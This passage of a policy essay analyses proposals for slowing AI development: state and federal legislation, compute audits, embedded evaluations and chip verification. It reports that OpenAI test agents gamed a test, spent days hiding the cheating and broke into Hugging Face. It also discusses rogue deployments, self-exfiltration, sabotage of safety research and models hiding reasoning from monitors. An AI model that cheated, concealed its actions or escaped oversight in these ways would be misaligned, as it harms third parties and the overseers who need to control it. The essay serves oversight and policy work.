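Timing is also a problem, because a law without an urgency clause would not take effect until 2028. A campaign that wants a slowdown in 2027 therefore needs either an urgency clause, which requires two-thirds of each house, or a place in the budget, as well as Becerra's signature. It would do better to focus its calls on the legislators who might withhold the last few votes needed and on the committees that hear the bills in the spring.

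The calls could be worth making anyway. At five minutes each, all 23,552 would take a little under 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. That is a small effort even if the true number needed is several times higher, or if the calls raise a bill's chances by only a few percentage points. But reaching the target would not guarantee that the law is safe. Somebody also has to know which amendment a legislator is being asked to accept that week and what it would do to the bill, and California has about 15 people for that work.

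## Lobbying Washington after a major AI incident

Jurkovic recommends lobbying the federal government only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face happens within six months of his essay. His other two recommendations for nontechnical people have no such condition.

Congress's record is a good reason to make lobbying conditional on a major incident. Lawmakers have long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026), and even narrow attempts have failed. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little in response. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled. Without a shock, Congress is unlikely to order several of the country's most valuable companies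 to slow their research within a year.

The six-month limit fits Jurkovic's overall deadline. An incident in mid-May 2027 would leave Congress six months before his 12 months run out.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating. Painter called the break-in an offshoot of that more ambitious effort.

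The direct harm was limited. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got into some internal datasets and obtained several of the company's credentials over a weekend. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, though on 16 July it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. Its staff worked around the clock to remove the intruder and rebuild the affected machines, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose AI was responsible, but OpenAI disclosed its part within the next week.

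The incident slowed some AI research. OpenAI announced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the weaknesses.

Officials responded quickly but did not change federal law. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*), and members of the House were proposing bills. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation to appear at the hearing on 30 September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

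### What "ten times as severe" could mean

Jurkovic's threshold is hard to define because different measures of severity give very different results. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no total cost, but suppose the response cost $5 million. An incident ten times as costly would do $50 million of damage, which is too little to change federal policy. MGM Resorts lost about $100 million to a cyberattack in 2023, and Congress passed no law in response.

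An incident ten times as long as a weekend outage would last about three weeks. Losing a major payment network for that long would be a national emergency, but an intruder can also spend three weeks inside a company without anyone noticing. An incident with ten times as many victims would hit ten companies instead of one. Congress would probably hold more hearings if those were software companies, and might pass a law if they were hospitals.

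For this recommendation, it is better to judge whether an incident is major by its political effect. The first incident produced letters, hearings and bills that stalled, so the next one would have to be bad enough to force a vote or make the president act. Deaths would probably do more than financial losses to bring that about.

But the damage an incident does is a poor guide to how dangerous the AI behind it is. If agents secretly sabotaged safety research inside their own company, they might hurt nobody at first, but the sabotage would be closer to the loss of control Jurkovic fears than an expensive cyberattack would be. The public might never hear of it. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never publicly report many incidents. Outside investigators could uncover some of them, but anyone who waits for a visible disaster may miss the most important warning.

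### Jurkovic's forecasts to July 2027

In an undated comment, Jurkovic gave quick forecasts for the period up to 1 July 2027, about seven weeks after the six months end.

| Event before 1 July 2027 | Jurkovic's probability |
|---|---|
| Another incident like Hugging Face, costing a real company days of work | 50% |
| The costliest cyberattack in history, above NotPetya's $10 billion | 60% |
| A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya | 10% |
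| Public reports that a near-frontier AI copied itself out of its developer's control without instruction | 25% |
| AI agents caught substantially sabotaging safety research, or trying to set up a takeover | 30% |
| A power cut of more than a day for over 10 million people in a country not at war | 5% |

NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, has been the costliest cyberattack on record for nine years. A 60% chance of a costlier one within months is therefore a bold forecast. It assumes that AI has made attacks much more dangerous than they were for most of those years. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos supported that assumption when he told the senators that AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". He also described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility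 had taken a basic precaution.

Jurkovic warns that his forecasts are correlated. Very capable, badly controlled agents would make several of the events more likely, so multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent would be a mistake. The chance of at least one of the first two events would be 80% if they were independent, but 60% if a new Hugging Face incident happened only in futures that also had a record cyberattack. Any attack ten times as costly as NotPetya would also break the record, so the chance of both the second and third events is 10%, rather than the 6% that multiplying would give.

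Jurkovic gives a 25% chance that an AI will copy itself out by July. If one does, he gives a 50% chance that its developer can't convince the AI safety community that every copy has been caught and deleted. Together, his estimates imply about a one in eight chance that an AI will be presumed loose on the internet by July.

The condition for federal lobbying has a 12.5% to 22.5% probability of being met if only an uncontained AI or a $100 billion cyberattack counts, depending on how much the two overlap. The probability is at least 60% if any record cyberattack counts. A $10 billion attack would easily be ten times as costly as the Hugging Face incident, but it might not create pressure for a pause. If criminals or a foreign government used AI as a tool, people might instead demand better defences and punishment for the attackers. People would have more reason to blame an AI company if its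 own agents had escaped.

### What Congress could pass

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representative Lori Trahan, is mainly about reporting and outside audits. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in a June draft called the Great American AI Act. A summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists loss of control, model theft and some kinds of deception among these incidents. The government could issue emergency orders only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. So the government would probably hear about another incident like the Hugging Face one but might not be able to stop it.

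Auditors would judge a developer's precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weak standard for someone who wants a pause, because a company that expects AI to cure most diseases could cite that benefit to justify a very large risk.

The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to what Jurkovic wants. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models the department considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that covered incidents include any loss of control, and unintended AI behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A company that defied a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that thought it was months from superintelligence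 might be willing to pay that.

The bill also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that was expensive to train. A company that did research without selling anything would not be covered. Shutting down the model that does a covered company's AI research would slow that research, but the company could switch to an older model. A pause would need an explicit limit on training new models and on using AI to improve AI.

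Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much stronger bill, which would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Representative Greg Casar is sponsoring the House version. The bill comes closest to Jurkovic's aim, but companies and senators who worry about China would fight it hardest.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. The Next Web reported in October that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

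Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most of Jurkovic's six months therefore fall in a new Congress. A contested bill will usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each house.

Competition with China will make those votes harder to find. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Ruben Gallego replied that a government that tightly restricts the internet was unlikely to let rogue agents run free. A disaster caused by an American company's agents might help Gallego's argument, but one that people blamed on China could lead them to demand faster AI development instead of safety.

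### What the president could do without Congress

President Trump's existing policy suggests he is unlikely to support a pause. In June he signed an executive order giving the government 30 days of voluntary early access to certain advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The final order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Still, it may be easier to persuade the president to reverse an order than to win over 60 senators.

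The legal limits could be more serious. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from that war, to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order in 2025. The act was designed to increase production, so using it to stop research would be a much larger step, and companies would probably challenge it in court.

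A president could avoid some of this trouble by asking the companies to pause voluntarily and having the Justice Department promise not to bring an antitrust case. In September, the heads of the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace, so they would find it awkward to refuse after a disaster.

The government moves much faster when an agency already has the power to act. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the plane in three days without needing a new law, and kept it on the ground for 20 months. No federal agency has comparable power over AI research, so giving an agency that power before a disaster would be more useful than trying to create it afterwards.

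### When disasters lead to strong laws

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major change becomes possible when people recognise a problem, a proposal is ready, and political conditions favour it. He called this opportunity a policy window and found that it usually closes quickly. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how Congress reacted to different kinds of disaster. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, partly because earthquake scientists and engineers had organised to press for it.

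In the autumn of 1937, a liquid drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The manufacturer had not tested the drug for safety, and the law did not require it to. Congress had been considering replacing that law since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it, and the president signed the bill in June 1938.

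The data breach at Equifax, a company that keeps credit records, led to much less. In 2017 Equifax disclosed that intruders had taken personal information about roughly 147 million people. Congress held hearings and later made it free to freeze a credit file, but it passed no general law requiring companies to protect personal data. Legislators had disagreed for years about whether such a law should override state laws, and they still disagreed after the breach.

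The Equifax breach had over a million times as many victims as the elixir, but the harm was hard to see or trace, while the parents of poisoned children knew exactly what had happened and which rule would have prevented it. Two cases can't prove a general pattern, but they suggest that people waiting for an incident ten times as severe should focus less on its size than on whether the public can see how a pause would have prevented it. That would be easier to explain for a break-in during a company's own test than for billions of dollars of damage from an unknown attacker.

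### Drafting the law before the disaster

Kingdon's account suggests preparing now, even if the lobbying has to wait. Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever text is available. The FRONTIER Act grew out of work that began before the break-in, and a statement in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited that week's events as a reason to pass it. A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office praised the sponsors of the kill-switch bill for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Neither bill had become law by early December, so having a text ready is not enough.

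Other people will have draft bills ready too. If a disaster happened in January, Congress could choose among bills on audits, reporting and emergency shutdowns, and a weak one could be the easiest to pass. That law might then override stronger rules in California, where the legislature could have acted faster. In that case, federal lobbying could undo the work of people following Jurkovic's second recommendation.

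The one real advantage of waiting is that a law can respond to what went wrong. A detailed bill written in advance might deal with escaped agents when the disaster involves a biological weapon, and it would give opponents months to prepare. Lobbyists could reduce both problems by drafting a short clause to add to whichever bill is moving through Congress. The clause might stop the training of more capable models for 90 days, limit the computing power companies use for AI research, and define who can extend the pause and on what evidence.

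Congress can act quickly enough for this to matter. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law is also a warning, because the government later used one section to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorise this. An expiry date would limit the harm from a badly written pause, but companies could wait for the pause to expire.

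The most likely mistake after a cyberattack is to pass a law that deals only with cyberattacks. Gaudette asked senators for better sharing of information about threats and a clearer federal contact for companies under attack. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. The law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not careless, when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. These proposals could all be worthwhile, and liability might even slow some risky tests, but a company racing towards superintelligence could treat a $50 million claim as a minor expense.

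A hurried law could also make the next attack harder to stop. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. If Congress reacted to a disaster by requiring stricter safeguards on every cybersecurity question, or by banning models like GLM-5.2, it could take tools away from victims without stopping companies from using AI to build more capable AI.

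## Technical work the essay recommends

Most of Jurkovic's technical recommendations are meant to stop companies from quietly ignoring limits on AI development, whether those limits come from a voluntary pact, California or Congress. He wants outsiders, with help from company staff, to measure what AI companies are doing and look for evidence of danger. He also wants some researchers to keep working on AI safety in case nobody slows down.

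### Measuring progress, automation and computing power

The groundwork that Jurkovic wants for a pause consists of three measurements, and a dishonest company could mislead outsiders about each.

| Measurement | What outsiders would need | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| How good the best internal models are, and how fast they improve | The models themselves, and the date each came into use | Hide its best model, or train it to do badly on tests |
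| How much research AI does, and how much faster it makes staff | Work logs, interviews and experiments with staff | Offer unrepresentative teams, or count tasks misleadingly |
| How much computing power goes to making AI more capable | Records of every job, plus chip purchases, rentals and electricity use | Leave chips off the records, or label capabilities research as safety work |

METR's assessment of Anthropic covered the first two, but it relied on test scores that the company supplied for its unreleased models. Evaluators would have to run the tests themselves to verify a pause.

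People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so the best way to measure it is to allow AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and forbid it on others. METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's models are far better, but staff may still misjudge their speed. A company can also claim too much in its own reports. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the company's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

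Computing power is easier to count, because a company owns or rents a definite number of chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a procedure with three steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including how many chip-hours it used, who ran it and whether the results feed into training.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. Work that improves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work.
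3. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

If a company has 100,000 identical chips, they provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the log adds up to only 65 million, the auditor knows 7 million are missing. This check won't find chips the company never declared, so the auditor also needs purchase records and electricity bills. Mislabelled jobs are harder to catch, and they matter more when the limit is strict. If a company may use 15% of its computing power on capabilities and disguises another 5% as safety research, it uses a third more on capabilities than the limit allows.

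Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, much longer than the delay the AI Futures Project expects from a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. They think a year would probably still be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to arrange a more durable slowdown. In their hypothetical example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company could recover some of the cost by selling more of its existing AI. Larsen and Dean published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

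### Embedded assessments

Speed alone doesn't show that a company's AI is dangerous, so Jurkovic also recommends embedded assessments to look for evidence of risk from inside.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside its own company, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. How much harm it can do depends partly on whether the company monitors all its agents, which a test of the model alone can't show. Apollo, which studies deception by AI systems, hopes to become an embedded evaluator and so stands to benefit from this conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

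Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

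Apollo suggests checking specific claims. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to say four things about a model:

- Its training did not reward it for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never tried to during internal use.
- People would detect any reasoning about doing so.

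Assessors can disprove the third claim with a single example from the company's logs. The second claim is much harder to check, because a model that detects a test may behave well until the test is over.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. A lot can change in three months at AI's current pace, so the ability to escalate may matter more than the reports.

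AI companies have started giving independent assessors more access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, three days after Jurkovic posted his essay. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

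### Access and time from company staff

One employee can do a lot to help evaluators. METR writes that an Anthropic employee started an exercise in which an embedded outsider attacked the company's defences to find weaknesses.

Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may be less candid. In METR's pilot, a company could withdraw without the public finding out, and could redact its own non-public information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons may have been reasonable for a first attempt, but they are essential in a pause, because each company will want to know whether its competitors are complying. METR wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

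Companies also have a legitimate worry about security. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key in March and used it to run public AI models on METR's account. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either incident, but it considered both near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Embedding reduces this risk because evaluators can read secret documents on the company's machines without taking copies away.

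### Whether evaluators could verify a US pause

Jurkovic thinks outside evaluators could mostly verify a US pause with "already precedented access". Companies have shown outsiders internal models, private reasoning and data on computing power, but no single company is known to have given outsiders all the access a pause would require. A complete, audited log of computing jobs would probably go further than any of these arrangements.

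A complete stop is easier to check than a slowdown, because finding one large training run is enough to show a violation. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate how fast the company is improving its models. Many employees would also know about the run, and any of them could report it.

The shortage of evaluators is a bigger problem. GovAI wants assessors to cover at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. If each area took two and a half people, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, covering five companies continuously would require about 38 people, not counting those needed to audit computing power.

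Money should not be the main obstacle. METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, which is tiny compared with what AI companies spend. Suitable evaluators are harder to find. They need expertise in testing the most advanced models, and Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Many people with that expertise gained it at AI companies that pay staff partly in shares. Demand for evaluators will also grow. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

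Jurkovic is therefore probably right about a pause that a few companies want to keep to. His claim is weaker for a company determined to cheat. METR says it did not design its pilot to provide robust accountability, so the pilot is a poor precedent for catching deliberate deception. Catching it would take surprise inspections and penalties, which companies are unlikely to accept without a law.

### Checking chips for a global pause

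Evaluators could not easily do the same work in other countries. China is unlikely to give Americans employee-like access to its AI companies, and the US would fear spying if Chinese inspectors asked for access to OpenAI. For a global pause, Jurkovic thinks the most important addition is a way to "verify this chip is running only inference". Inference means using a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions, whereas training changes the model. Such a check would let companies keep selling their existing AI while they stopped developing new models.

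Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model can run on a much smaller group. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups so that large training runs became impractical. They could also record a random sample of a chip's inputs and outputs, then rerun the inputs through the declared model on a machine they trust. If the outputs clearly differed, the chip was probably running something else.

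Researchers have worked on such checks for several years. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Companies would keep records that explain these copies, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues found that countries could eventually verify an agreement in six largely independent ways, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested, and they are unlikely to be ready for worldwide use within Jurkovic's 12 months.

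Even a perfect inference check would not rule out AI research during a pause, because AI agents that do research are also running inference. A country could have its agents invent better training methods during the pause and use them as soon as it ended. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the inference was for, which is much harder to learn from a chip.

Simpler checks could support a cruder pause. If countries agreed to shut down their largest data centres completely, inspectors could check whether the buildings were drawing power. A shutdown would be very expensive for the companies, so governments would probably accept it only briefly or after a disaster. In another comment, Jurkovic suggests that blocking new data centres could slow training a good deal. He cites a guess by the chatbot Claude that 50% to 70% of the computing power in today's largest training runs came online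 in the past 12 months. A freeze on construction would be easy to verify because satellites can photograph large building sites.

### Practising before a real pause

Jurkovic wants companies to start practicing pausing and pacing now, because they won't have time for trials once AI takes over the research. One of his posts is titled *We urgently need to practice before we can pause*, and he explains the idea in a comment. He sees pausing and pacing as many different actions, most of which become easier once somebody has done them. He disagrees with people who think the world will get only one chance to pause AI and should save it for the most dangerous moment.

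For example, a company could stop all capabilities research for a weekend while evaluators searched its logs for jobs that were still running. They might find a group of chips missing from the logs, or an experiment that nobody knew how to classify. It would be better to discover such problems before an emergency.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that a company pausing alone doesn't have to wait for everyone to agree on definitions. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with others to strengthen the definition. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a full pause a blunder but still wants people to work out how pacing would operate, because Leicht expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version later if no one does.

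The weekend drill would test the logs and the staff, but a company gives up almost nothing in two days, so the drill would reveal little about whether the company would stop for three months while a competitor caught up. Longer drills would test that better, but they would also bring back wolajacy's worry that frightened investors might not return. A company could also use easy drills to look responsible and never attempt a harder one. Publishing a schedule of longer drills in advance would at least let outsiders see when the company backed out.

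### Whether better evidence would lead to a pause

Anthropic is the best test so far, and the result is discouraging for Jurkovic. Amodei rejected a pause at the end of November, even though METR had given warnings and evaluators were already working inside the company.

Executives can read uncertain evidence however suits them. METR's range of estimates is wide enough that one person can see a mild improvement and another an emergency. Irving argues that companies don't tend to act on ambiguous evidence, though he mainly discusses evidence about what their competitors will do. More measurement could narrow the range, but a company can still wait for the next report, and under Jurkovic's forecast there may be only a few more reports before AI takes over the research.

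Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on what result would make them stop, who would decide whether it had occurred, and what would let them resume. Otherwise the evaluators' work may change little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development.

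Evidence can still influence people outside the company's management. Jurkovic's own call for a slowdown relies heavily on METR's assessment, and employees and legislators could use a clear finding in the same way. The technical work therefore depends on his other recommendations, because somebody has to use the evidence to press those who can order a stop.

### Making the first automated researchers safer

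Research on alignment and control matters most if nobody slows down. In his comments, Jurkovic gives a more than 50% chance that companies race ahead and start recursive self-improvement within three years. The first automated researchers are the priority because they would help build every later system.

This work is more practical than it used to be. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei compares studying the dangers of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act as agents, deceive people and cheat, so researchers can study these behaviours directly and test ways to prevent them.

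Researchers also need to be able to read a model's written reasoning. A company could lose this ability by training models to reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read, or by punishing models for writing suspicious thoughts, since they might learn to hide the thoughts and behave no better. Larsen and Dean cite avoiding neuralese as an example of a safeguard that makes a company use its resources less efficiently. Keeping reasoning readable may therefore mean accepting a weaker or more expensive model, and Jurkovic wants people inside the companies to make their employers more willing to do so.

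He also wants them to press for more computing power for safety research. In Larsen and Dean's invented example, the share of the company's computing power used for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. Outsiders could use the same audited logs to check whether a company had kept a promise to make such an increase. Extra chips help only if researchers have useful experiments to run on them, so the companies would probably have to move people to safety work as well.

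Better control of automated researchers could bring the intelligence explosion forward, because a company that trusts its AI more may give it more research to do. If the company would have handed that work over anyway, the safety research is a clear gain. On Jurkovic's forecast for 2027, most companies probably would hand it over anyway.

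## Whether people should drop work that pays off later

Jurkovic wants some technical people to continue their present work, but he thinks most nontechnical people should probably drop their current plans and press a company or a government for a slowdown. He makes an exception in an undated comment, where he writes that another kind of work "seems very valuable" if it aims at things that will pay off very soon. By that standard, a lawyer drafting a bill for 2027 could carry on, but someone setting up a three-year fellowship probably couldn't.

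Anyone deciding whether to switch has to estimate how likely the short timeline is, how much they would contribute by switching if it is right, and how much they would lose by switching if it is wrong. A person could agree with Jurkovic's forecast and still have good reasons to continue their current work.

### When fast work beats slow work

Suppose someone can either lobby for a slowdown or build a training programme for future civil servants. To keep the example simple, assume that lobbying helps only if the decisive period, when people can still determine how advanced AI turns out, falls within a year. The programme helps only if that period comes later. Call the chance of the early date *p*, the good that lobbying would do in that case *F*, and the good that the programme would do in the other case *S*. Lobbying then has an expected value of *pF* and the programme has one of (1 − *p*)*S*,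 so lobbying is better when

F / S > (1 − p) / p

| Chance that the decisive period falls within a year | How many times as much good fast work must do |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 35% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 65% | 0.5 |

Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year gives a multiple of 2. The AI Futures Project's range of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 gives multiples from 1.9 down to about 0.5. Jurkovic's median of early 2028 puts the chance for the next 12 months a little under 50%, so the multiple is slightly more than 1. Even his forecast alone therefore doesn't favour fast work in this simple case, and a person also needs some reason to think they would achieve more by lobbying.

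These forecasts are about when AI systems will arrive, while *p* is about people's last chance to change the outcome. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when a system with particular abilities arrives from the point of no return, which could come earlier. If superintelligence arrives in spring 2028 but nobody can stop it after autumn 2027, *p* is higher than it would seem from the forecasts.

However, the forecasts also apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose *p* is 40% in that case, and there is a one in four chance that companies or governments will slow AI down without this person's help. The chance of an early decisive period then falls to 30%, and the required multiple rises from 1.5 to 2.3.

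The example also understates the value of fast work, because a Californian law passed in 2027 could still restrain companies in 2032. If fast work keeps 30% of its value when the decisive period comes later, the multiple at *p* = 35% falls from 1.9 to about 1.2. If it keeps half, the multiple falls just below 1. Slow work probably loses more of its value when the decisive period comes early, since a half-trained civil servant is not much use in an emergency.

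### How much one more person adds

People can often do more good by joining a small effort than a large one, because the first few workers take the best opportunities. This makes California attractive, since it has about 15 full-time workers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from mid-2026, makes a similar case for advocacy in general. It estimates that about 500 people work on AI safety governance, and that the United States has roughly 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

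If advocacy and research are equally important, and the value of an extra worker is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, one more advocate does 3.6 times as much good as one more researcher. Moving from slow research to fast advocacy would then be worthwhile whenever *p* is above 22%. This use of headcounts is generous to advocacy. The essay's author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

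The essay also gives a reason to doubt that newcomers can work quickly. It cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 53rd. If a personal conversation does so little, a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will probably do almost nothing. Officials need to hear the same message repeatedly, from people who don't seem to be working together. Someone who starts lobbying in January for a measure in California's June budget has only a few months to make that happen. Newcomers don't need original ideas, though, because much of the job is repeating what others have said.

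A person's own skills can matter more than these averages. A researcher might be half as effective as a typical lobbyist and lose three of the 12 months to finding a job and learning it. The lower effectiveness would cut the advantage from 3.6 to 1.8, and the lost time would cut it to about 1.4, which is too little to justify switching at *p* = 35%. A former legislative aide who already knows the committee staff and could start immediately would easily have a large enough advantage.

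Some people would also have to change employers to lobby for legislation. Many AI safety groups are charities, and US tax law doesn't let a charity make such lobbying a substantial part of its work. The limit doesn't apply to pressing a company to slow down or asking a governor for an executive order, so a charity's staff could do those things without leaving.

Searching for a faster project takes time too. Someone who drops a project that might succeed by 2029 and spends four months looking for a quicker one may end up with a worse project and only eight months to do it. The abandoned project might also have produced something useful before it was finished.

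### What people lose if the date is later

Some work takes years to finish. In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Worley (2026) describes turning to philosophy in 2020 to write a book that would help other people work on AI safety. He finished it in 2026. Someone who began a similar book now and took as long would finish more than four years after Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence.

But work that pays off later usually survives a year's break. If the civil service programme could restart in 2028 with 30% of its value lost, lobbying would need to do only about 0.6 times as much good as the programme at *p* = 35%. For people who can take leave and come back, being able to resume their work is a better argument for Jurkovic's advice than anything in the forecasts.

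Many people can't drop work that pays off later. The founder of a small organisation may have staff to pay and a grant that runs out, and a doctoral student who leaves may lose their place. An official whom both parties trust for neutral advice might never regain that trust after a year of campaigning against AI companies.

The decisive year may also keep turning out to be later than expected. If each year has a 35% chance of being decisive, there is a 27% chance that three years pass without a decisive one. Someone who postponed slow work each year would by then have done none of it, even though it would have been most useful in that kind of future. Someone who followed Jurkovic's published medians since 2024 would already have had to change plans more than once.

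Valentine (2025) raised a similar worry in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, guessing that in 2028 people would say timelines had turned out slightly longer than they thought, but AGI was still just around the corner. Valentine compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise endlessly without getting any higher. Valentine suggested that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like mid-2025, and compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level.

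AI has changed so much since then that this condition looks unlikely to be met. The habit is still a good one, and people who switch could write down beforehand what evidence, by what date, would lead them to return to slower work. Todd found that most forecasters had been too slow, which is a reason not to set that date too early.

### How a whole field should divide its effort

A field of several hundred people can do both fast and slow work, although one person usually has to choose between them. Suppose 100 people are available and *p* is 35%. Assume again that fast work is as important if AGI comes soon as slow work is if it comes later, and that the value each extra worker adds is inversely proportional to the number already doing that kind of work.

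| People on fast and slow work | Relative value of one more fast worker | Relative value of one more slow worker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fast, 90 slow | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 35 fast, 65 slow | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 fast, 40 slow | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The next person should join the fast work if 10 people are doing it, but if 60 are, someone should return to work that pays off later. On these assumptions, the best share of fast workers is *p*. To justify moving most of the field to fast work, Jurkovic therefore needs either a *p* above 50% or a reason to think fast work is more important.

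Jurkovic has a plausible reason. If superintelligence comes early, companies will have had less time to solve alignment, so people will have more danger to reduce. If fast work in the early case is worth twice as much as slow work in the later one, the best share of the field to put on fast work at *p* = 35% rises to 52%. That would barely support "most", and nearly half the field would still do slower work.

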